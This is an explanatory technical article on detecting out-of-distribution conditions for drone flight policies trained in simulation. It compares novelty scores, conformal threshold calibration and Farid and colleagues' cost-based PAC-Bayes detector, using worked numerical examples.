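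Fewer obstacles usually make flying easier, but a detector can still flag the change as out of distribution. Farid and colleagues simulated courses with only four obstacles, on which the policy's average cost was almost the same as in training. Two standard detectors, which look for unusual scores in the network's output, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%.

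Wind can change the right manoeuvre without changing the depth image. A pillar looks the same in a crosswind as in still air, so a monitor that checks only images misses the change. The definition based on model scope also fails, because it assumes one correct answer for each input. Sinha and colleagues class such a change in an unobserved factor as a concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. The cost-based definition still works, because stronger wind leads to closer passes and collisions. An operating limit on wind speed would work too, if the operator has a wind sensor or a reliable forecast.

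The step from simulator to hardware combines all these difficulties, because the images, motors and air can differ. These differences don't necessarily make the policy perform worse. Farid and colleagues' detectors didn't flag this step as OOD in ten flights with synthetic depth images.

### Reasons to treat real flight as out of distribution

Under the literal definition, every real flight is out of distribution, and this determines which evidence still applies. Guarantees such as those of Farid and colleagues, or the one for Curcio and colleagues' simulated quadrotor, hold only for conditions drawn from the distribution that produced them. A guarantee that expected cost is at most 0.10 in the simulator does not by itself limit the policy's cost in a real building.

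A guarantee could carry over if someone knew how far apart the two distributions were. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same set of conditions. Because every cost lies between 0 and 1,

C_D′(π) ≤ C_D(π) + d

If d is 0.05, the guarantee of 0.10 becomes 0.15. But d is at least as large as the difference between the real and simulated images. If a program can always tell them apart, d is 1, and the inequality allows any cost. Yu and colleagues' real and simulated images remained easy to separate even after alignment, so this limit would probably be useless for their drone.

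The other reason is that rare failures may not occur in a small number of flights. As the previous section showed, ten flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of one in four. Failures caused by a lasting condition may also not appear until that condition occurs, and then happen repeatedly.

### Reasons not to

An alarm that is always on has no practical value, as the example of 100 flights in the first section showed, because it can't change anyone's estimate of the danger. Let P(danger) be the share of flights that are dangerous. After an alarm, the probability of danger is

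P(danger | alarm) = P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) / P(alarm)

If every real flight sets off the alarm, both alarm probabilities are 1, and the probability of danger given an alarm is just P(danger). An operator who believed one flight in ten was dangerous still believes that after the alarm. The alarm also could not signal later changes that matter, such as the first flight at night, because it was already on during the day.

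Many policies also transfer well, as flights by Lee and colleagues and by Nascivera and colleagues showed. Yu and colleagues' drone flew well on images that a program could distinguish from simulated ones, so the distance between the distributions poorly predicted how much the shift would harm the flight.

These successes are weaker evidence about the next policy than they seem. Researchers tend to publish the policies that worked, often after fixing ones that didn't, as Lee and colleagues did when their drone sank. A new team with a new drone is more likely to have a policy that still needs fixing.

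The arguments on the two sides partly concern different decisions. An assessor who decides, once, whether a drone may enter service needs to know that guarantees established in simulation no longer hold in real flight. An operator needs to know whether today's flight is unusual, and an alarm that is always on can't show that. An engineer can accept both arguments by not counting simulation as proof of safety, and by comparing sensor readings in service with those from earlier real flights instead of with simulated ones.

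### Unknown until enough flights

A third position leaves the question open at first. Farid and colleagues' detectors return "unknown" when the flights don't support either "out of distribution" or "within distribution" with the chosen confidence. On this view, the shift from simulation to hardware counts as "unknown" at the first flight, and the results of later flights change the verdict.

Deciding how many flights are enough is difficult because the cost-based definition has no margin. A policy that performs exactly as well in reality as in simulation lies on the border between WD and OOD, and more flights would never settle which it is. In Farid and colleagues' simulated tests, the detectors often returned "unknown" when the costs were close to those in training. The operator therefore has to choose a tolerance, such as a cost at most 0.05 higher than in simulation or a crash rate below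 5%. Establishing the crash rate alone with 95% confidence would take 59 flights without a crash. The operator should fix the tolerance before flying, because it is tempting to relax it after a disappointing result.

Consider a company that wants to use a drone to inspect shelves in a warehouse.

| Position | Before regular service | Alarms during service |
|---|---|---|
| Real flight is OOD | Give simulated safety results no weight; fly only in a netted area or with a very cautious policy; collect real data and retrain | Would be on for every flight, so the company needs a different trigger |
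| Real flight is not OOD | Rely on the simulated results after a few successful flights | Only for changes beyond the step to hardware |
| Unknown until enough flights | Start at low speed with nobody nearby and a pilot ready to take over; remove restrictions when the flights meet the tolerance | For signs of new conditions, which return the status to unknown |

Flying slowly limits the damage from a crash and can also reduce the shift. Sinha and colleagues note that a drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres in regions where its designers have little data. But evidence from slow flights doesn't necessarily apply to fast ones. If the company raises the speed limit after 59 clean flights, or lets the drone fly while forklifts are moving, it has changed the conditions and should start a new count of clean flights.

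## Checking sensor readings for novelty during flight

A company that treats its warehouse as "unknown until enough flights" needs the drone to detect when conditions change. The usual tool is a novelty score, which measures how much a sensor reading differs from a set of reference data. The engineer has to choose the formula, the reference data and the threshold for the alarm. Most research is about the formula, but the other two choices matter at least as much for a policy trained in simulation.

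### Scores from the network's output

The cheapest scores need no extra network. A classifier produces one raw number for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. For raw outputs z_1, z_2 and so on, the probability of answer k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the highest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as a warning sign. Classifiers tend to be more confident on familiar images, so a low maximum suggests an unfamiliar one. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probability is misleading on its own and more useful for comparing images.

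MaxLogit uses the highest raw output instead of the highest probability. Suppose a policy gives three manoeuvres the raw outputs 5, 3 and 1 for one image, and 2, 0 and −2 for another. The highest probability is 0.87 both times, because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. MaxLogit gives 5 and 2, reflecting the network's weaker response to the second image. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), MaxLogit beat the maximum softmax probability on all three measures for two large image collections.

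These scores work only for a policy that chooses from a fixed set, such as a library of motion primitives, because a policy that outputs a thrust or a velocity has no list of probabilities. A low maximum probability can also occur on familiar input. If a pillar stands straight ahead with equal room on either side, a good policy may give the left and right turns a probability of about 0.5 each, even if it met thousands of such pillars in training. Farid and colleagues compared both scores, as standard detectors, with cost-based ones.

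### Reconstruction and likelihood

Other scores come from a separate model of the reference data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a reading into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the reading from them. It trains only on reference data, so it should rebuild familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, gives the score as

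score = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

where x is the reading, f compresses it and g rebuilds it. The score is the sum of the squared differences. Take three depth pixels of 2.0, 2.0 and 5.0 m that the autoencoder rebuilds as 2.1, 1.9 and 4.8 m. The score is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. If the camera fails on the middle pixel and returns 0, and the autoencoder still fills in 1.9 m, the score rises to 3.66.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images on a robot that steered by camera. When the autoencoder rebuilt an image badly, the robot stopped relying on its learned network and switched to a cautious behaviour that needed no learning. In familiar kinds of places, it drove 50% faster than with the cautious behaviour alone. In new places, it could safely collect more training data, so that those places became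 familiar.

*OOD-RL-Bench* notes that a powerful autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar readings accurately, so the method can miss them. It also warns against treating the score as a probability that something is wrong.

The reading x can include the drone's command and the motion that followed, so a weak battery or a crosswind can raise the score even when the camera image looks normal. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) applies an autoencoder to short windows of drone flight data. During normal flight, the score stayed below 0.05 in most windows. In one example, the score's pattern matched visible instability in the drone's behaviour, and the drone then entered an unsafe area about 300 seconds into the flight. A related method trains several networks to predict the drone's next state and uses their disagreement as the score, because they tend to disagree more where they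 had little training data.

A normalizing flow estimates how probable a reading is under the reference distribution. It is a chain of reversible transformations that turns a simple distribution, usually the bell curve, into one that resembles the data. To score a reading x, the software runs the chain backwards to find the matching point z on the bell curve, then corrects for how much the chain stretches or squeezes the space. For a single number the rule is

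log p(x) = log p_bell(z) + log |dz/dx|

Suppose the reference clearances have a mean of 4 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, and the flow has learned z = (x − 4) / 2. A clearance of 4 m gives z = 0 and a log-likelihood of −1.6. A clearance of 10 m gives z = 3 and a log-likelihood of −6.1, so it is much less likely. Real flows do the same with hundreds of numbers at once. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a common design in which each step leaves some of the numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate how far to scale and shift the rest, which makes the step easy to reverse. The system in that paper applies the flow to the signals inside an image network instead of to the pixels, and so does a robot-vision method that *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews.

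### Switching controllers in a simulated cave

*Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025) tested a flow-based score on a simulated quadrotor that had to reach a goal in a cave. At each step, software describes the surrounding 6 × 6 × 6 m of space by the distance from each point to the nearest surface. A network compresses this description from 864 numbers to 128, and a flow estimates how likely the compressed description is in the drone's training environment. When the score shows that the drone is far enough outside the training distribution, a safety controller replaces the learned one.

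The learned controller draws 1,024 possible command sequences at each step, simulates each one 1.25 seconds ahead, and averages them with more weight on the better ones. It learns which sequences to draw, given the surroundings and the goal. The safety controller searches a map for a path, surrounds the path with a chain of obstacle-free spheres, and computes a smooth trajectory inside them.

Ward and colleagues used two pairs of environments, training the system in one environment of each pair and testing it in both. The small pair was a 30 m cube with a single large block in it and another cube of the same size with 23 pillars. The large pair came from scans of the course for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government robotics competition. There, the drone trained in mine tunnels about 3 m across and then flew in a large chamber. Each controller made 100 flights per environment between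 random points more than 25 m apart. The table gives the share of flights that reached the goal and the average time of those successful flights. Its final column shows the sampling method without any learned part.

| Environment | Learned | Safety | Switching | Sampling without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block (training) | 100%, 36 s | 100%, 40 s | 99%, 39 s | 98%, 35 s |
| Pillars (new) | 71%, 28 s | 94%, 60 s | 92%, 51 s | 93%, 37 s |
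| Tunnels (training) | 88%, 43 s | 93%, 145 s | 92%, 46 s | 90%, 46 s |
| Chamber (new) | 76%, 38 s | 86%, 133 s | 84%, 51 s | 78%, 41 s |

Switching raised the success rate among the pillars by 21 points over the learned controller, a gain far too large to be due to chance. The gains of four points in the tunnels and eight in the chamber could be luck. The paper doesn't count collisions separately, so a failed flight may have ended in a crash or failed to reach its destination without crashing.

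The times suggest how the score behaved. In the tunnels, the switching drone was almost as fast as the learned controller, so it must have used that controller most of the time. Among the pillars, it was nearly as slow as the safety controller. Although the chamber was new, the drone's speed there was again much closer to the learned controller's, perhaps because two of the chamber's passages resemble the training tunnels.

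Ward and colleagues suggest two reasons why switching succeeded slightly less often than the safety controller alone. The score may have missed some unfamiliar situations, or the safety controller may fail more often when it takes over in mid-flight. Among the pillars, the sampling method without learning did as well as the switching drone and took 14 seconds less, so the monitor there mainly made up for problems that the learned part had caused.

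The experiment ran entirely in simulation, and the score used exact distances to every surface. The safety controller also planned its path on a map of the whole cave, which a rescue drone would rarely have.

### Which data to use as the reference

Ward and colleagues could use the training environment as the reference because they tested in the same simulator. On a real drone, that reference can make the score useless.

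Simulated depth images have no holes where depth values are missing, so an autoencoder trained on them was never trained to reconstruct holes. A real stereo camera produces holes in most frames, so the novelty score can be high throughout the flight. Yu and colleagues' real and simulated images remained easy to tell apart even after the alignment that made the drone fly well, so a sensitive score would probably flag that drone's harmless images too. An engineer can raise the threshold until the alarm stops, but smoke or a failing lens would then trigger it only by pushing an already high score higher.

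The alternative is to use real flights as the reference. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) takes this approach for robots in general. It runs the finished policy in the real world under normal conditions, uses a pretrained network to convert the camera images into lists of numbers, and stores them. During later use, it raises an alarm if the current image is too far from even the closest stored one. On a drone, this would make the holes in the depth images count as normal.

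This reference covers only the conditions on those flights. If they all took place by day, the score may flag every night flight, even if the policy was trained in the dark in simulation. The score can also miss a fault that was present on all the reference flights. If the lens was always dusty, dust won't raise the score, and a clean lens might. More flights help only if they add new conditions, so thirty flights along one aisle on one morning are a poor reference for a whole warehouse.

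A third option is to compute the novelty score from the policy's internal signals instead of the images. If training has taught the network to ignore texture, a new texture should barely change those signals or the score. A high score is therefore more likely to reflect a change that matters to the policy, but the score would also miss changes that the network wrongly ignores.

### Ranking policies before any of them flies

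Comparing a policy's signals on simulated and real images can help before flight as well. Domain randomization is supposed to make the real world look like one more variation of the simulator. If it has worked, real images should not seem novel to the policy. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, use this to choose among many policies without running any of them on the robot:

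1. Test each policy in simulated scenes that it did not train on, and record its performance.
2. Run each policy in its own training scenes, record the signals in one layer of the network, and fit a mixture of bell curves to them.
3. Feed the same set of real images to every policy and compute how likely its signals are under its own mixture.
4. Rescale both results so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, and multiply them.

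Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 50% of simulated tests, and their average log-likelihoods on the real images are −40, −25 and −20. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the simulation results are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the real-image results are 0, 0.75 and 1. The products are 0, 0.56 and 0, so the second policy has the highest score. Multiplying the results guards against a policy that does well in simulation but has a low likelihood on real images, and against one that has a high likelihood only because it hardly responds to its images. The method is crude because the worst policy on either test always gets 0, however small its deficit.

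Leibovich and colleagues tested the method on 60 policies for a robot arm that had to pick up a small cube. To find the true ranking, they gave each policy 49 real attempts and repeated the whole series, which took about 130 hours. Success rates ranged from 0 to 92%. Across 225 combinations of settings, the combined score agreed better with the true ranking than simulated performance alone in 87% of cases, and better than the novelty score alone in 86%. The combined score needed very little real data, and results were similar with 64, 100 and 704 images.

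Adding the real images improved the agreement by 53% on average when the simulated test scenes had no randomization, but by only 5% when they were heavily randomized. Engineers who already test policies in widely varied simulated scenes therefore have less to gain from adding real images.

The study does not show that the method works for drones, and real images are harder to choose for a drone. The arm's camera stood still, so even the first image of each attempt showed the whole task, whereas a drone's camera moves with the drone and its first image may show little more than the take-off area. Leibovich and colleagues note that if there are several ways round an obstacle, the images have to include all of them. A pilot could collect a suitable set by flying through the real building along several routes. At 20 frames a second, 64 frames are about three seconds of video, and neighbouring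 frames are almost identical, so the images should come from many different places.

The images also contain no information about thrust, battery or delay. The method only ranks policies, so even the best of 60 could be unsafe.

### From a false alarm per frame to a false alarm per flight

Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts a fixed share of ordinary images, commonly 95%. That is reasonable for a collection of separate photographs, but a drone checks a new frame many times a second. Suppose the threshold allows a false alarm on just 1% of ordinary frames. At 20 frames a second, a 30-second flight has 600 frames, so the expected number of false alarms is

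600 × 0.01 = 6

At the common 5% setting, a 30-second flight of 600 frames would produce an average of 30 false alarms. If frames were independent, the chance of completing that flight without a false alarm at the 1% setting would be 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so false alarms in practice come in bursts and more flights have none, but they would still interrupt many normal flights.

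Averaging the score over time removes isolated spikes, so *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* averages it over four consecutive windows. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, smooths over 50 samples, with the most weight on the latest. At 20 samples a second, that would cover 2.5 seconds, in which a drone at 5 m/s travels 12.5 m. Smoothing this heavy may suit a robot arm, but it could delay a drone's alarm until after a collision.

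A better remedy is to calibrate the threshold on whole flights instead of single frames. The engineer makes ordinary flights, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold from those scores. A new flight then raises no alarm if its highest score stays below the threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses this approach for robot arms, with a threshold that about 90% of the calibration runs never exceed.

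The method is a form of conformal prediction, which turns any score into a threshold with a known error rate. Take 19 calibration flights and one new flight, all under the same conditions. Each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score of all, so the chance that it is the new one is 1 in 20. If the threshold is the highest score from the 19 flights, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% per flight. In general, with n flights and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the highest scores, where

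k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this rule. With 19 flights and a 5% rate, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest score. With 18 flights, k is still 19 but there are only 18 scores, so no threshold based on the data can guarantee 5%. A 10% rate needs at least 9 flights, and a 1% rate needs at least 99. With 39 flights, the 5% threshold is the second-highest score, so it depends less on one odd flight.

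Some systems omit the "+ 1", including *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which treats its error rate as approximate. The omission makes a large difference when there are few calibration flights. With ten flights, even setting the alarm threshold at the highest calibration score allows a false-alarm rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%, whatever the target.

A single high threshold for the whole flight can miss novel readings. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes setting the threshold from the highest score as simple but conservative, because one noisy moment, perhaps at take-off, determines it for the rest of the run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold that changes during the run to match how the score usually changes on successful runs. This suits a robot that repeats the same task. A drone may be near a doorway ten seconds into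 one flight and in open space ten seconds into the next, so a threshold for the tenth second would mean little unless the route were always the same.

### What the guarantee assumes

The argument about the 20 flights works only if the flights are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new flight with any of the others would not change the odds. The scores can follow any distribution, but the calibration flights must be like the later ones. Single frames are not exchangeable because each depends on those before it, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out for robots in general. Whole flights can be exchangeable if each one starts afresh.

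Calibrating in simulation breaks this assumption because real flights are not exchangeable with simulated ones, even if an engineer uses 10,000 simulated flights to set a very precise threshold. If holes in the depth image push every real score above the simulated ones, the false-alarm rate is 100% instead of 5%. Scores can also be too low. Real images may be smoother than simulated ones and easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, which can keep the score below the threshold even when something is wrong.

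The novelty score can come from simulated data, provided that the threshold comes from real flights. The false-alarm rate is then valid even if the score is poor, though a poor score will miss more novel readings.

Real calibration flights also go out of date. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists changes in the environment, operators' behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in service. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that the scores of successful runs stayed similar on tasks absent from calibration, which is encouraging but was observed only on particular robot tasks. A five-minute drone flight has ten times as many chances of a high score as a 30-second one, so the calibration flights should be as long as the normal ones. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot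 Policies*, adds up a score over the whole run, which catches small but persistent irregularities. This total keeps growing during the run, so it is even more sensitive to flight length.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 19 flights the engineer might have made. A particular set may contain only quiet flights, which would make the threshold too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9^19, or 13.5%.

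### Setting the threshold for dangers nobody has seen

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Choosing a threshold that also catches real problems requires some examples of problems. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied which examples help.

The study tested monitors meant to reject images that a classifier had got wrong. It used three image collections, two network designs and four scores, including the maximum softmax probability. For each of nine threats, such as blur, unfamiliar objects or deliberate attacks, it tuned the threshold separately on four sets of images: ordinary images only, ordinary images plus examples of that threat, ordinary images plus the other eight threats, and all of these together. With two ways of tuning, this made 1,728 experiments.

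Tuning on examples of the actual threat gave the best thresholds. Without such examples, tuning on ordinary images alone worked best, and adding the other eight threats didn't reliably help. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of unrelated threats spreads the scores so widely that no threshold separates the errors well. They conclude that a monitor can't be expected to handle an unforeseen threat as well as it handles known threats in tests.

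The measure used for tuning also mattered. Tuning with F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right, produced a monitor that rejected every image in 116 of 864 early experiments. Dang and colleagues did better with the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. A monitor that catches 80% of errors and accepts 90% of correct answers scores √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85, while one that rejects everything scores 0.

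For a drone, this is a reason not to tune on a random assortment of fog, blur and noise. If a safety analysis identifies low sun through the warehouse doors as a danger, recordings of low sun are more useful. Tuning on ordinary data is also harder for a drone than for the classifiers. The classifiers got some ordinary images wrong, so both halves of the geometric mean had data. Twenty successful flights may contain no errors, in which case the engineer can control only the false alarms.

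Engineers can instead calibrate the monitor to limit missed dangers. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) assume that engineers run a few trials in the new place before regular service, including some in which the vision system fails. They set the threshold so that the monitor catches, with high probability over a whole run, the moments when the vision error exceeds what the controller can tolerate. Their main test used a simulated aircraft that taxied down a runway, steering by camera with a network trained on clear mornings. When rain began, the position estimates degraded at once, and without the monitor all 20 aircraft in their example ran off the runway. Calibrating the monitor took orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining the network would have.

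The same counting argument applies to dangerous flights, so limiting missed dangers to 5% takes at least 19 examples of danger. On a real drone, that could mean 19 crashes or near misses. Virtual obstacles would make these examples easy to collect, but a novelty score that depends on camera flaws would not work on computed images, which lack those flaws.

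## Detecting harmful shift from the results of flights

Farid and colleagues judge a policy by the costs of its flights, so they need neither the reference readings that a novelty score requires nor the examples of danger needed to choose a good threshold for it. Their detector compares the average cost of a few real flights with a guaranteed limit on the cost in training, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

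*Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and Majumdar, 2021) introduced a detector that either raises an alarm or does not. The detector in the longer version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025, can also classify conditions as within distribution (WD) or return "unknown".

### A limit on the cost in training

Nobody can compute the expected cost in training, C_D(π), exactly, because the simulator can produce endless environments. The average over the environments used in training is too optimistic, since training adjusted the network to do well on exactly those. PAC-Bayes theory (from "probably approximately correct" learning and Bayesian statistics) supplies an allowance for this optimism. The procedure has three steps:

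1. Before using the m training environments, choose a probability distribution over networks, called the prior P₀. Here it is a bell curve for every weight in the network.
2. Shift and reshape the bell curves until networks drawn from them do well in training. The result is the posterior, P.
3. Draw one network from P and keep it. This network is the policy π.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected cost is then no higher than the bound

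B = C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)

C_S(π) is the average cost on the training environments. D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. The allowance √R is therefore larger when fitting the training data changed the network a lot, and smaller when there are more training environments. Training minimises the sum of the cost and the allowance. The bound that Farid and colleagues use covers the single network that flies. Many older bounds of this kind cover only the average over many networks drawn from P, so testing them would mean flying many networks through every course.

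The drone experiment used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior, with δ = 0.01. With 10,000 environments, the allowance is at least 0.033, even if the posterior is the same as the prior. The 2021 version gives B = 0.222.

An appendix to the later version estimates the expected cost itself at 0.149, from 50,000 new environments. It doesn't state the threshold radius, the distance from an obstacle below which a flight incurs a cost. The radius is probably 300 mm, because at 500 mm the paper describes test environments that cost 0.3 less than training. Costs can't be negative, so the training cost at 500 mm must be at least 0.3.

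### From flight costs to a verdict

Suppose the drone makes n real flights with an average cost of C_S′(π). Even if real flight is no worse than training, this average could be high by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. For n independent numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).

Farid and colleagues apply the inequality in two ways. One is a p-value, the chance of an average at least this high if the real expected cost is no higher than the training cost. With τ as the amount by which the average exceeds B (or 0 if it doesn't),

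p ≤ exp(−2nτ²)

The detector raises an alarm if this limit is below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. If ten flights average 0.70, then τ = 0.70 − 0.222 = 0.478, and the limit is exp(−20 × 0.478²), or about 1%.

The other way is a confidence interval, which also estimates the size of the harm:

ΔC = C_S′(π) − γ − B, where γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, the real expected cost exceeds the training cost by at least ΔC. The detector raises an alarm if ΔC is positive. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, which together allow a false alarm rate of up to 5%, γ is 0.40 for ten flights. An average cost of 0.70 gives ΔC = 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.222 = 0.08, so this test also raises an alarm.

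The later version adds a lower limit on the training cost, C_S(π) − √R. The confidence-interval test then has three outputs:

- out of distribution (OOD), if the average real cost minus γ is above the upper bound B
- within distribution (WD), if the average real cost plus γ is no higher than the lower limit
- unknown, in all other cases

The p-value test has the same three outputs and performed slightly better, but only the confidence-interval test guarantees limits on both false positives and false negatives.

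### The drone experiment

The drone was a Parrot Swing, a small quadrotor that can also fly like a fixed-wing aircraft. Farid and colleagues recorded each of its motion primitives several times with a Vicon motion-capture system. When the policy selects a primitive in simulation, the simulator replays one of its recordings at random, so the simulated drone moves as the real one did.

Each training course has nine cylinders, placed at random between 4.5 and 7 m ahead of the drone and up to 3.5 m to either side, with at least one gap wide enough to fly through. To train the prior, the simulator flew every primitive through every course, and the network learned to prefer the ones that stayed farthest from the cylinders.

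For the real flights, the researchers generated random layouts in the same way and set up real obstacles to match. The policy's only input was the depth image computed from the tracked obstacles. The threshold radius was 300 mm, so a pass at 120 mm had a cost of 0.6. The researchers made ten flights in each setting.

| Setting | Result of ten flights |
|---|---|
| Fewer obstacles | No alarm |
| Narrower gaps | No alarm (1 − p at least 0.81, ΔC = −0.11) |
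| Training layouts, no wind | No alarm |
| Training layouts, fan at full power (about 5 m/s) | Alarm |

Both measures rose steadily with wind strength. This is an advantage over novelty scores that use the policy's output, because wind doesn't show in a depth image.

The simulated courses with only four obstacles, described earlier, were the opposite case, a visible change that does no harm. The policy's expected cost on them was 0.02 lower than in training, yet the two novelty scores flagged 100% and 98.6% of the sets of ten courses. The cost-based test flagged 0.1%. The researchers had set the scores' thresholds to allow 5% false positives on training environments. In the 2021 version, which had a threshold radius of 300 mm instead of 500, the scores flagged 95.7% and 50.9%, and the cost-based test again flagged 0.1%.

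The figure is low partly because the test responds only to harm. But a test that rarely raises an alarm would also flag almost nothing here, so the comparison means little without knowing how sensitive the test is to harm. In the same simulations, the novelty scores flagged small increases in cost more often than the cost-based test did. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their test is conservative about moderate shifts.

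### How much harm ten flights can reveal

The p-value test raises an alarm at the 5% level when exp(−2nτ²) is at most 0.05, which means

τ ≥ √(3.0 / (2n))

For ten flights, τ must be at least 0.39. With a bound of 0.222, the flights must have an average cost of about 0.61 to flag a shift, roughly four times the estimated training cost. Flagging a smaller average excess over the bound takes more flights: 17 for an excess of 0.3, 38 for 0.2, and 150 for 0.1.

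Suppose that each flight either ends in a collision, which counts as 1, or stays well clear of everything, which counts as 0. Six collisions in ten flights give an average of 0.60, which is too low to trigger the alarm, so at least seven are needed. The table shows how often the alarm would sound for drones with different true crash rates.

| True crash rate | Alarm after 10 flights | Alarm after 40 flights |
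|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 6% |
| 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 17% | 87% |
| 70% | 65% | over 99% |

If a drone crashed on half its real flights, a ten-flight test would miss the problem five times out of six. But three crashes in three flights are enough to raise an alarm, so the test detects severe failure quickly. Farid and colleagues also found quick detection with a simulated robot arm that had learned to pick up mugs. When they gave it bowls, four or five attempts were enough to detect the change.

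The flights through narrower gaps show how much the test can miss. A 1 − p of 0.81 corresponds to an average cost about 0.29 above the bound. The reported ΔC of −0.11 fits this, since 0.29 − 0.40 = −0.11. If the bound was 0.222, these flights had an average cost of about 0.51, more than three times the estimated training cost, and the test still raised no alarm. About 18 flights with the same average cost would have raised one.

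Allowing more false alarms makes the test more sensitive. If the permitted rate is 40% instead of 5%, γ falls from 0.40 to 0.22 for ten flights, and the alarm threshold falls to an average cost of about 0.44. The flights through narrower gaps would then have triggered the alarm. In the simulations, the actual false-alarm rate stayed below the permitted one, so a 40% limit is less extreme than it sounds. Farid and colleagues suggest such settings for safety-critical work, and in one example they allowed up to 90% false positives but only 10% false negatives.

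The actual rate is lower because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable costs possible. With a crash rate of 22.2%, the exact chance of six or more crashes in ten flights is about 1%, but the inequality gives an upper bound of 5.7%. A test designed for crash counts would therefore have raised the alarm at six crashes.

A tighter bound on the training cost would help less. An engineer can fly the finished policy through 50,000 fresh simulated courses and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound of 0.149 + 0.007 = 0.156 with 99% confidence. Ten real flights would then need an average cost of 0.54 instead of 0.61 to be flagged, and the flights through narrower gaps still would not be. PAC-Bayes is more useful when fresh environments are hard to get. With a fast simulator, detection is limited mainly by the number of real flights.

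### The finding about the step to hardware

The flights without wind used the same kind of layouts as training, so the only shift was from simulation to hardware. Farid and colleagues report that their detectors did not flag this shift as "OOD in a task-relevant manner". On the figures above, the lack of a detection after ten flights shows only that the average cost was below about 0.61. The real drone could have flown three times as badly as the simulated one without triggering the detectors, as it did in the narrower gaps.

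The ten flights couldn't have produced a WD verdict either. WD requires the average real cost plus γ to be no higher than the lower limit on the training cost. The appendix puts the training cost at 0.149, and γ is 0.40 for ten flights. Even if every flight had zero cost, γ would fall to 0.149 only after 73 flights. The test needs more flights than that, because the lower limit is below the training cost by an allowance of its own. If 0.149 and 0.222 belong to the same policy, the lower limit is about 0.076, and the test needs about 280 zero-cost flights.

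With ten flights and this training cost, the test could return only OOD or unknown, and it returned unknown for the step to hardware. It found no evidence of harm, but the experiment doesn't show that the step was harmless.

A sharper test could have given a WD result sooner. If the real expected cost were at least 0.149, the chance of 19 flights in a row with a cost of 0 would be at most 0.851^19, or under 5%. Nineteen flights is realistic, though each would have to stay at least 300 mm from every obstacle.

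The step from simulation to real flight was probably small in this experiment. The primitives were recorded from the drone itself, so they already included its real thrust, drag and motor delays, and several recordings of each one captured some of the variation between flights. The images were computed, so they lacked the flaws of a real camera. The obstacles were cylinders, as in training. In training, the policy also chose a single primitive for each course from one image. If the real flights worked the same way, the drone didn't have to respond to its own errors, a process in which small mismatches tend to grow.

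The remaining difference between simulation and flight came mostly from variation between executions of a primitive, changes in the battery or the air since the recordings, and small tracking errors. A policy that sends thrust commands fifty times a second based on real camera images faces a much larger shift. The Princeton result is weak evidence about such a policy, even if the drone in the experiment flew as well as it did in simulation.

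### Why the test is valid on hardware

The false-alarm guarantee holds on real flights even when the detector has low power and the policy was trained in simulation. By contrast, a novelty threshold set on simulated flights loses its guarantee on a real drone.

The proof does not require the simulator to resemble reality. The PAC-Bayes bound applies only to the simulator, where the training environments came from, and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the real flights. The detector then subtracts one cost from the other. If the real drone does no worse than the simulated one, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, however much the images and motors differ.

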